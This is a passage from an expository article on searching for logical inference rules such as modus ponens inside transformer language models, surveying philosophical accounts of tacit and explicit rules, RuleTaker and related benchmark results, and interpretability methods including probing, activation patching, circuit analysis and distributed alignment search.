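# Searching for Logical Rules Inside Transformer Language Models

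## What it would mean for a language model to contain a logical rule

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. Language models can also make deductions. Given "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", a model will usually write that the match is off. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens, in which "if P then Q" and P together imply Q. It is an inference rule, a pattern of reasoning that is valid whatever P and Q are. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have been looking for something in these models that corresponds to such a rule.

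Programmers of the 1960s and 1970s hand-coded rules for processing language, as Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, broke English sentences into parts and turned them into commands for moving blocks around a simulated world. Nobody had to search for the rules in these programs, because anyone with the source code could read them. The code of a modern language model describes only how to multiply and add its weights, and nobody wrote a rule of logic into those weights.

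AI systems now produce proofs of major theorems that a computer checks step by step, so the open question is how they deduce, not whether they can. A checked proof is valid whatever process found it, so it reveals little about that process.

### A deduction, and the network that has to make it

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated a large set of small logic puzzles in simple English, now known as RuleTaker. One puzzle contains the facts "Bob is big" and "Bob is round", some facts about Alan, Charlie and Dave, and several rules, including "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". Bob is big, therefore rough, and therefore green. Each "therefore" is one use of modus ponens, since "Big people are rough" means "if someone is big, then they are rough". "Bob is kind" is false, because the only rule about kindness requires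 someone young and round, nothing in the puzzle makes Bob young, and these puzzles count whatever does not follow as false.

Almost all modern language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose one receives the text "Bob is big. Big people are rough. All rough people are green. Bob's colour is" and has to predict the next word. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

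A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from some positions to others. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then, leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W^h x_j, \qquad \text{then} \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i).$$

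Here $h$ runs over the heads, $W^h$ is a weight matrix that determines what head $h$ copies, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. To set those shares, the head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the receiving position and a key vector $k_j$ for each position it might copy from. Each share is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, so a closer match between query and key gives a larger share. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

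The model might arrive at "green" in three steps. A head in an early layer could bring "big" from the sentence about Bob to the final position, a head in a later layer could use "big" to find "rough", and a third head could use "rough" to find "green". Whatever the mechanism, the model has to complete the whole deduction between its first layer and its last, unless it writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought).

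### Three things that go by the name of rule

"Big people are rough" is a rule in the everyday sense. It is a stated rule, meaning a conditional given in the prompt. It is false of actual people, and the next puzzle may contradict it. Inside the network it exists only as vectors at the positions of its four words and the positions that copy from them, and only while the prompt is in context.

Modus ponens does not appear in the puzzle. If the network has anything that corresponds to it, it must come from the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, although it may be visible in the vectors whenever the network uses it.

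The weights also hold many learned regularities about particular subjects. Clark and colleagues give the example that a parent's parent is a grandparent, which a network can learn from descriptions of families without anyone stating it. Their own task, RuleTaker, differs because it draws new facts and rules at random for each puzzle, so having learned that big people tend to be rough would not help with the next one. A model could therefore have learned many regularities and still be unable to apply a stated rule about invented creatures.

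These are easy to confuse. An experimenter who finds where a model stores "Big people are rough" has found a stated rule, but may still not know whether the model implements modus ponens.

### Obeying a rule and containing one

A pocket calculator obeys the laws of addition but contains no statement of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this example in 1982 to distinguish several ways a system can represent something, and Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, develops it. A system represents something explicitly if it physically stores an item with that content and uses the item. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit items. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. The calculator represents the laws of addition in neither way. Its circuits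 are built so that the answers come out right, which Dennett calls "tacit" representation. As Spitzer explains, the circuitry is what makes the calculator add, not something it consults to find out how.

Spitzer also considers a calculator that works from a lookup table. The table's entries are explicit, because the device retrieves and uses them, but each is a single sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4 or 2 + 3 = 5. None of them states the general law of addition, so finding explicit items in a machine does not show that it contains an explicit rule.

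Philosophers disagree about what makes a content explicit. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts two views. On the classical view, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended, a content is explicit only if a distinct physical unit encodes it by its form, much as a printed sentence does. On the procedural view, which Steiner associates with David Kirsh among others, explicitness depends on how readily the system can use the content. Most people recognize the number seven immediately from the numeral 7 but have to work it out from "the square root of 49", so the second expression carries the same information less explicitly.

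Neural networks fit the classical view badly. They commonly store many contents across the same units, each unit playing a part in several of them, and someone who insists on a separate inscription for each rule has decided the matter before doing an experiment. The procedural view suggests a more useful standard. An explicit rule, in the sense that matters for the experiments on language models, is an internal state that stands for the rule itself and that other parts of the network read, so that changing the state changes which inferences the model draws. Such a state can be a pattern spread over thousands of units. A tacit rule is one mechanism that carries out all inferences of a given form, with no state that stands for the rule. (Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that some rules have to be hardwired in this way.)

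A model may have neither and still give the right answers by using a shortcut, which is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in the data without any inference. For example, a calculator that adds one to whatever number comes first gets 6 + 1 and 41 + 1 right, and a tester who tries only sums ending in "+ 1" will conclude that it can add. Similarly, a model that outputs "green" for the prompt about Bob's colour may have deduced the answer or just repeated the only colour word in the text. If the sentence "Young people are blue" is added, the shortcut no longer gives a single answer, because the text contains two colour words.

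### Davies's test

A collection of right answers is not enough to establish that someone has a tacit rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this point against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides a speaker who cannot state any.

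Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system contains a rule if, for a group of transitions from input to output that share a pattern, it has a component that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". Budding (2025) applies this idea to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower passes through one internal process and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate through another. In a second version, the network has memorised each sentence separately. The two versions may behave identically, but an experimenter can distinguish them by altering their internal processes, a point Budding credits to Davies and Gareth Evans. Altering the shared Eiffel Tower process in the first network changes the answers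 to all the Eiffel Tower sentences together, while altering one pathway in the second changes only one answer.

To test whether a model has a tacit rule for one form of logical inference, researchers can collect many inferences of that form on different subjects, such as Bob's roughness, cats chasing dogs, and made-up words. If the model has the rule, a single internal cause contributes to the conclusion in every case, and disturbing that cause affects all of the inferences.

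In real experiments, a common cause can be too general to count as a rule. The last step of a transformer, which turns a vector into word scores, contributes to every modus ponens the model performs, but also to everything else it writes. A common cause can also be a shortcut, such as a single mechanism that repeats colour words and so produces many correct answers. The cause therefore has to match the form of the inference. It should operate in the valid cases, whatever they are about, and it should not produce the same conclusion in invalid cases that look similar, such as "if P then Q; Q; so P". A cause that passes this test could still be either a tacit or an explicit rule, since both would be common causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find a state that represents the rule and show that changing it changes the inferences.

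Davies doubted that neural networks of this kind could pass. The internal pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", and without a feature that all the relevant inputs share, there seems to be nothing to trigger the same mechanism each time. Budding replies that a transformer represents words with similar meanings as vectors that are close together, and that this closeness can serve in place of the identical feature Davies wanted. As evidence, Budding cites a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related prompts.

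Budding calls this preliminary, and it also concerns a fact rather than a logical rule. The edit points to one cause behind many sentences about a single fact. Those sentences are close in meaning partly because they share a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, but two instances of modus ponens may share only their logical form.

### Why right answers do not settle it

Clark and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa-large, a transformer that takes in a whole text at once and here returns a verdict of true or false, on puzzles of limited depth. Depth is the number of successive rule applications that the proof needs. They then tested each copy on new puzzles like those in its training, and on deeper ones. The accuracies, in percent, were these:

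| Greatest depth in training | New puzzles of the same kind | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

By the usual test, which uses puzzles of the same kind as those in training, all four models have mastered their task, but their scores on depth 5 differ widely. The scores near 10 percent are much worse than guessing, probably because a model that cannot reach a conclusion follows the convention of treating it as false, and so gets exactly the provable cases wrong. The model trained to depth 3 did impressively, and models trained on these puzzles also scored above 90 percent on five of six variants of two rule sets that other people had written by hand, so it may well have something like a general procedure. Clark and colleagues said that their models reproduce the input and output behaviour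 of a formal reasoner, and left open whether that is reasoning.

Later work gave reason for this caution. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimpleLogic, whose puzzles have the same if-then form as RuleTaker's but hardly any variety of language. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023) cites that work for the view that language models deduce by relying on statistical artifacts of the data rather than on general rules. Such artifacts are hard to avoid. For example, a random puzzle with more rules has more routes to any given conclusion, so the number of rules alone helps to predict the answer "true".

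Pirozelli and colleagues trained 21 models. Almost all came close to solving RuleTaker and scored above 90 percent on SimpleLogic. To test whether this skill transferred between datasets, they trained RoBERTa-large on one dataset, froze it, and trained a small new classifier on its output for another. The version trained on SimpleLogic scored 92.4 percent on SimpleLogic and 51.0 percent on RuleTaker, where guessing gives 50. Training on RuleTaker raised the score on SimpleLogic from 61.2 percent, the figure for a model with no training in logic, to 62.9.

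If either model had learned a tacit modus ponens that works on any subject, we would expect more than that. But the result doesn't show that neither had. The classifier gets only one vector per puzzle, and the frozen model might have a working mechanism that the other dataset's unfamiliar layout doesn't trigger. There was also some transfer in another case, where training on LogicNLI, which covers a wider range of logic, brought the RuleTaker score to 69.4 percent.

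In a more controlled study, *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small networks to find variable values that make a formula true. Each formula combines up to five variables with NOT, AND, OR, XOR ("one or the other but not both") and IFF ("both or neither"). For example, setting both a and e to true satisfies "a XOR NOT e". Every type of network they tried got at least 87 percent right on the standard test, which is less impressive than it sounds because on average about half of all complete assignments satisfy a formula in this dataset. They also found a surface cue in the original data, whose formulas branched mostly to one side. Networks trained on those formulas lost at least 25 percent in accuracy on mirror-image ones, so they balanced the data before going further.

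For the main experiment, Langedijk and colleagues removed certain combinations of operators from training. Some networks, for instance, saw many NOTs and many ORs but never NOT applied to an OR. The networks handled most unseen combinations, but when the missing combination was NOT applied to another operator, standard transformers failed on even the simplest formulas that contained it. Building the formula's tree structure into the network helped in some cases but did not eliminate the problem. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that a standard transformer has to learn a separate negation for each operator, which in Davies's terms would mean several causes where logic has one rule. Their networks had under two million weights, so the finding may not carry over to large language models. The evidence is also still only a set of scores, and a network with a single negation mechanism that was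 active only in familiar contexts would fail the same formulas.

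## How probing, causal tracing and circuit analysis work

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "A implies B. A is true. Is B true?" and gives "yes" a higher score than "no". To study how it reached that answer, researchers can record its activations, which are the numerical values in its heads, MLPs and residual stream during the run. They can also overwrite some of these values partway through a run and see whether the answer changes. Probing uses only recorded activations, while activation patching, most circuit analysis and distributed alignment search overwrite some of them. The example uses RuleTaker's convention that any statement that does not follow from the premises counts as false, so the answer to "A implies B. C is true. Is B true?" is "no".

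### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector as input and predicts some property of the prompt. To find out whether the model registers that a conclusion follows, an experimenter could write a few thousand puzzles like the toy problem, record the residual stream $h$ at the last token of each, and label each recording 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if it does not. A linear probe then estimates

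$$P(\text{follows} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training fits the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ to the labels without changing the language model. If the probe also predicts the labels of new puzzles, the recordings contain enough information to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

A successful probe does not show that the model inferred the conclusion, because the probe may have computed it from the premises. Suppose one entry of $h$ is 1 when the prompt contains "A implies B" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when it contains "A is true" and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that gives both entries a weight of 1 and sets $b = -1.5$ gets a positive sum only when both premises are present. It predicts perfectly that B follows, even though the vector encodes only the premises. A probe with its own hidden layers can compute much more than this.

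A flexible probe can also memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a way to measure how much it does so. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these labels too. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can only learn them word by word. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task is the probe's selectivity. If a probe for "B follows" scored 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on random labels for the queried words, most of its success could be memory. Scores of 90 and 55 would be better evidence, despite the lower headline figure. (The probe that adds up two premises would pass this check, since it memorises nothing.)

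Another comparison uses an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper's equivalent test runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a transformer, with random weights. A simple probe could still tell favourable from unfavourable sentences better than chance. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still lead to different vectors. A probe for logical conclusions should therefore do better on the trained model than on randomised copies of it. Twenty such copies are enough for a significance test at the usual 5 percent level.

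Even a property that training put in a model's activations may have no effect on the answer. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers for the residual stream. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes, this matrix has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, which the multiplication discards. A probe could read a property from the nullspace without error even though no later part of the network receives it.

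*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry the information, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Probing tests only the first condition. It may show that the vectors hold the stated rule "A implies B", or that the conclusion is available by layer 12. But explicit and tacit rules are both defined by what they do in the network, and an experimenter has to intervene to find that out.

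### Activation patching

The basic intervention takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "A implies B. A is true. Is B true?" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt of the same length with a different answer, such as "A implies B. C is true. Is B true?" The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter replaces an activation, such as the output of one head at one token, with its value from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "yes", the activation carried something that the answer depends on.

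To measure how far it moves, researchers usually take the logit difference $\Delta$, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". (Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes "yes" about 20 times as probable as "no".) Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, define the recovery as

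$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 in the patched run. The patch closes 3.2 of the 4.0 gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so the recovery is 0.8. The preferred answer flips here at a recovery of only 0.25, where the logit difference crosses zero. Counting changed answers can therefore give quite a different impression of the same patch from averaging recovery.

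Nguyen and colleagues call this score sufficiency. To measure necessity, they copy the corrupted activation into the clean run and see how much of the original behaviour is lost. If the difference fell from 3.0 to 2.6, the loss would be 0.4 out of 4.0, or 0.1. A head can score 0.8 on sufficiency and 0.1 on necessity if other heads carry the same information or take over when it fails. For the same reason, the sufficiency scores of several heads need not add up to 1.

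Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to look for where GPT models store facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored the clean activations one location at a time. With noise, researchers don't have to write a matching prompt, but it can put the network into states that no text would produce.

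High recovery can also be trivial. Patching the whole residual stream at the final token after the last layer always gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the model computes its answer only from that vector. The informative results are the layers and positions where recovery first appears, and the individual heads that account for it.

### How the choice of corruption decides what turns up

A patch can have an effect only if the activation differs between the two runs. Each of the following changes turns the answer to the toy problem from "yes" to "no", but patching identifies different parts of the network for each one.

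| Part changed | Corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A implies B. C is true. Is B true? | where the model carries which letter is true |
| Rule | A implies C. A is true. Is B true? | where it carries what A implies |
| Query | A implies B. A is true. Is C true? | where it carries what the prompt asks about |
| Direction | B implies A. A is true. Is B true? | where it carries which way the rule runs |

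When the experimenter changes the rule or the query, a model can get both answers right with a shortcut, such as outputting "yes" whenever the queried letter has appeared before. Patching would then locate that shortcut. Reversing the rule rules out the shortcut because it keeps every letter.

The location of the patch also matters. Nguyen and colleagues patch heads at the altered words to find those that read a fact or a rule, and at the token just before the model's choice to find those that act on it. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, patch a head's queries, keys and values separately. The queries and keys select positions, and the values are the vectors the head copies from them. If a head uses the question to find the relevant rule, then changing the question and patching only the head's query vector should change the answer. So should exchanging the positions of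 two rules and patching only the head's keys at those positions. If only the values matter, the head attends to the same place in both runs and copies whatever is there.

All four corruptions in the table change the answer word along with the logic, so a component that holds only the finished "yes" will score as well as one that holds "the condition is met". *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) separates the two with a standard rule, which outputs "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and a reversed rule, which swaps the two words. In one test, the base prompt has the standard rule and a large number, so its answer is "dog". It receives an activation from a prompt with the reversed rule and a large number, whose answer is "cat". If the activation carries the truth of the condition, the answer stays "dog", because the condition is true in both prompts. If it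 carries the answer word, the answer becomes "cat". Patching from a prompt with the reversed rule and a small number gives the opposite pattern, so the two tests together show which kind of information each layer carries.

Finding a stated rule by patching is fairly direct, since the experimenter can replace "A implies B" with "A implies C" and see what changes. Modus ponens is harder to find because the network, if it applies it at all, does so in every run with a valid inference, so swapping activations between two such runs won't change it. Patching can still provide the evidence Davies's test requires by showing that the same head matters at the same step whatever the puzzle is about, and that it stops promoting "yes" when the rule is reversed.

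### From single heads to circuits

One important head does not explain a deduction, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. For the toy problem, a circuit might contain a head that finds the rule ending in the queried letter, another that checks whether the rule's condition is among the facts, and a third that raises the score of "yes". The standard example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for a different task. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, and it has to supply the missing last word, "Mary". According to a summary by Makelov and colleagues, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, "John". Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal in their queries, attend to the other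 name, and copy it to the end.

To establish that one head feeds another, researchers use path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, whereas path patching changes it for one recipient. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If $x$ is the recipient's normal input, $o$ the sending head's normal output and $o'$ its output on the corrupted prompt, the recipient gets

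$$x' = x - o + o',$$

while the other heads keep their original outputs. The experimenter can restrict the change further, to the recipient's queries, keys or values. A drop in the logit difference then shows that information passed along this particular connection.

Ablation disables a component. The experimenter may set its output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or substitute its output on an unrelated prompt. Setting the output to zero is the crudest method, because later layers may never have received a zero there in training and may fail for that reason alone. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads. They also test the ablated models on general knowledge, since a head that the model uses for every task would look necessary for logic too.

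These tools extend the two scores from single activations to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary if disabling it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Hong and colleagues test sufficiency by giving everything outside the circuit its activations from the counterfactual prompt. If the toy problem's logit difference were still 2.6 after this replacement, the circuit's sufficiency would be 3.6 out of 4.0, or 0.9. A circuit that passes both tests may not be the only one. *Dead Salmons* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among those that were both faithful to the network and as small as possible.

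Researchers often add the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\, N(x_\ell),$$

where $N$ is the final rescaling and $W_U$ the matrix that turns a vector into scores for words. For the toy problem, one might see "B" rank highly in the middle layers and "yes" overtake it later. The logit lens amounts to a probe whose weights come from the model itself, so it cannot memorise labels. But a middle layer may store "yes" in a form that later layers have still to convert, and then the lens will miss it.

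A tacit rule is a mechanism, so circuit analysis is the natural way to look for one. A circuit that passed Davies's test would be good evidence of a tacit rule. An explicit rule instead requires a state whose content the experimenter can change.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

To look for a state that represents something specific, an experimenter writes down an algorithm that could solve the task and checks whether the network has a counterpart for each of the algorithm's variables. For the toy problem, the algorithm might set a variable $V$ to "true" if the prompt asserts the rule's condition, then use $V$ to answer the question. An interchange intervention copies the state thought to correspond to $V$ from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt.

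For example, the base could be "A implies B. C is true. Is B true?" and the source "D implies E. D is true. Is E false?" The correct answer to both is "no". But $V$ is false in the base and true in the source, so after the swap the algorithm's answer to the base becomes "yes". If the network's answer also changes to "yes", neither the source's letters nor its answer word can explain the change. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

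The theory behind this is causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues state its central condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

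The network's counterpart of $V$ is unlikely to be a single unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, looks for it among the linear subspaces of a layer, meaning sets of directions that may each cut across all the units. Let the columns of a matrix $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The swap is then

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + Q Q^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

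which replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest. Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts $Q$ until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The experimenter then measures the interchange accuracy on pairs of prompts that played no part in the training.

Geiger and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike in being "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the results. They report that this algorithm's variables did not correspond to any groups of units, but appeared once the researchers rotated the coordinates of the layer. For logic, success with $V$ would mean that the model explicitly represents whether a rule's condition holds. Modus ponens is the step in this algorithm that uses $V$, so success with $V$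 would not yet mean that the model explicitly represents modus ponens.

### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

DAS optimises for an effect on the answer, and Makelov and colleagues showed that it can achieve this effect without finding the state the model normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It computes three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, from the input $x$, then outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, for a total of $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

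Patching a run with input 1 from a run with input 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the first two units, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so by the usual test this direction carries the input. Yet the third unit still holds 1. The patch used variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

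The same thing can happen inside an MLP, where the nullspace contains many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in GPT-2 Small that would make the model respond as if the two names had appeared in the other order, completing the sentence about the milk with "John". They searched in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it. In this table, a 100 percent fall in the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits on average.

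| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A single direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, while replacing the whole MLP, which includes that direction, has none of the intended kind. Removing the part of the direction that the next matrix discards ought to make no difference, but it eliminates most of the effect. The residual stream direction behaves as a real carrier should. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the queries of three heads that copy the name, since no direction in it is invisible to every later component.)

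In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider a direction that changes 4.2 percent of answers a failed search, and the fall in logit difference a misleading score. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three that each produced a 50 percent fall would together change the answer. Both points are fair, but the low share of changed answers doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows of the table.

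Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the copying network. They take its third unit, which does carry the copied value, remove the disconnected part of that direction, and patch from input 5 into input 1 as before. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject this unit. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, though, and they left the shortened vector as it was. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5. The misleading mixture then also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction once the disconnected ones are removed. The example is too small to settle whether the check works.

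Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted directions that made a larger model, GPT2-XL, give one landmark's city when prompted about another. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction overfits its pair and shows only that the source's answer can replace the base's. Training on many examples and testing on others would have avoided this. The experiment on names did test on different names and sentence templates.

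The dispute bears on the edit that changed where the model places the Eiffel Tower, which Budding offers as evidence for a common cause. Makelov and colleagues show that the kind of changes Meng's team made to an MLP's weights are closely related to patches along one direction, and can also work through a dormant pathway. This would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. An edit that carries over to paraphrases therefore does not prove that the model normally retrieves the fact from the edited layer.

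### Maps that fit any network

DAS uses only linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. The alignment map translates a layer's activations into the coordinates in which the swap takes place. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any reversible function, then under a few conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to any output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

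In the toy problem, if a layer keeps all prompts distinct, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the whole prompt from the activation, compute the value $V$ would have, and store it in the coordinates reserved for $V$. After a swap, the map back can produce an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so all the logic is in the map. Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, arguing that almost any physical object runs any program if the notion of correspondence is loose enough.

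Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on the task with the two names, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters (weights). The hypothesised variable was the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, interchange accuracy on the largest model was close to perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 steps. Interchange accuracy reached 100 percent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this last result, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

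The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. These came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the restriction. In some cases the linear map also scored higher on the task than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. The restriction could also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a way that no linear subspace captures, though Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored this way. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't exclude the dormant pathways in MLPs, because those pathways are linear.

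Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they deny that this explains much. An explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs that were not used to find the map, and a map that stores the answers to known prompts cannot do this. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this view, because interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training.

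Some control experiments are stricter than others. Thavarasa and Sukumar compared their direction for whether the condition is true with a random direction of equal length, and found recoveries of 0.67 and 0.03 respectively, so the size of the push alone does not explain the effect. But a random direction is a weak control when an optimiser has selected the other direction for its effect, because an illusory subspace would beat it just as easily. A fairer comparison runs the same optimiser on a network with random weights, or on shuffled labels. Testing on new words is stricter still. Thavarasa and Sukumar also fitted a subspace that exchanged "dog" and "cat" in every test swap in all three models they studied, but it almost never worked on "fox" and "owl".

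## Three small transformers trained to deduce

Patching and circuit analysis are easiest to interpret in a small network that performs a single task. Several groups have trained such networks to deduce, and three of these models answer almost every test question correctly using quite different procedures. One looks up a stated rule, writes down what follows, and looks up the next. Another searches backwards from the goal before it writes anything, and the third tries out truth values instead of following a chain of rules. All three take every premise from the prompt, unlike models that deduce from facts stored in their weights.

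### Looking up one rule after another

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, gave a model five implications and asked whether a sixth follows from them. In their main example, the implications are C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, where ">" means "implies", and the query is A>F. The query follows because applying modus ponens five times, starting from A, yields B, C, D, E and F. The letters vary from puzzle to puzzle, the implications come in random order, and the chain may break before it reaches the end. About 469 billion puzzles are possible, far too many to memorize.

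The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. Its training examples contained a chain of thought, so it learned to write "A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F" before writing a 1 for "follows". If the chain breaks, it has to write the implications up to the break, fill the remaining places with underscores and finish with a 0. After training on 3,072 examples, it solved nearly all of the 1,024 held-out puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

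The model begins by copying A, the first letter of the query, and writes ">". It then has to find what A implies, a step that Maltoni and Ferrara call rule completion. In every stated rule, the first layer has copied the letter before the ">" two places forward, so the vector at the B of "A>B" contains both letters. The first layer has also copied the model's own A one place forward, onto the new ">". In the second layer, the head's attention query at this ">" therefore contains A, and it best matches the key at the B of "A>B", where the first layer put a copy of A. The head copies B from that position, and the model writes it.

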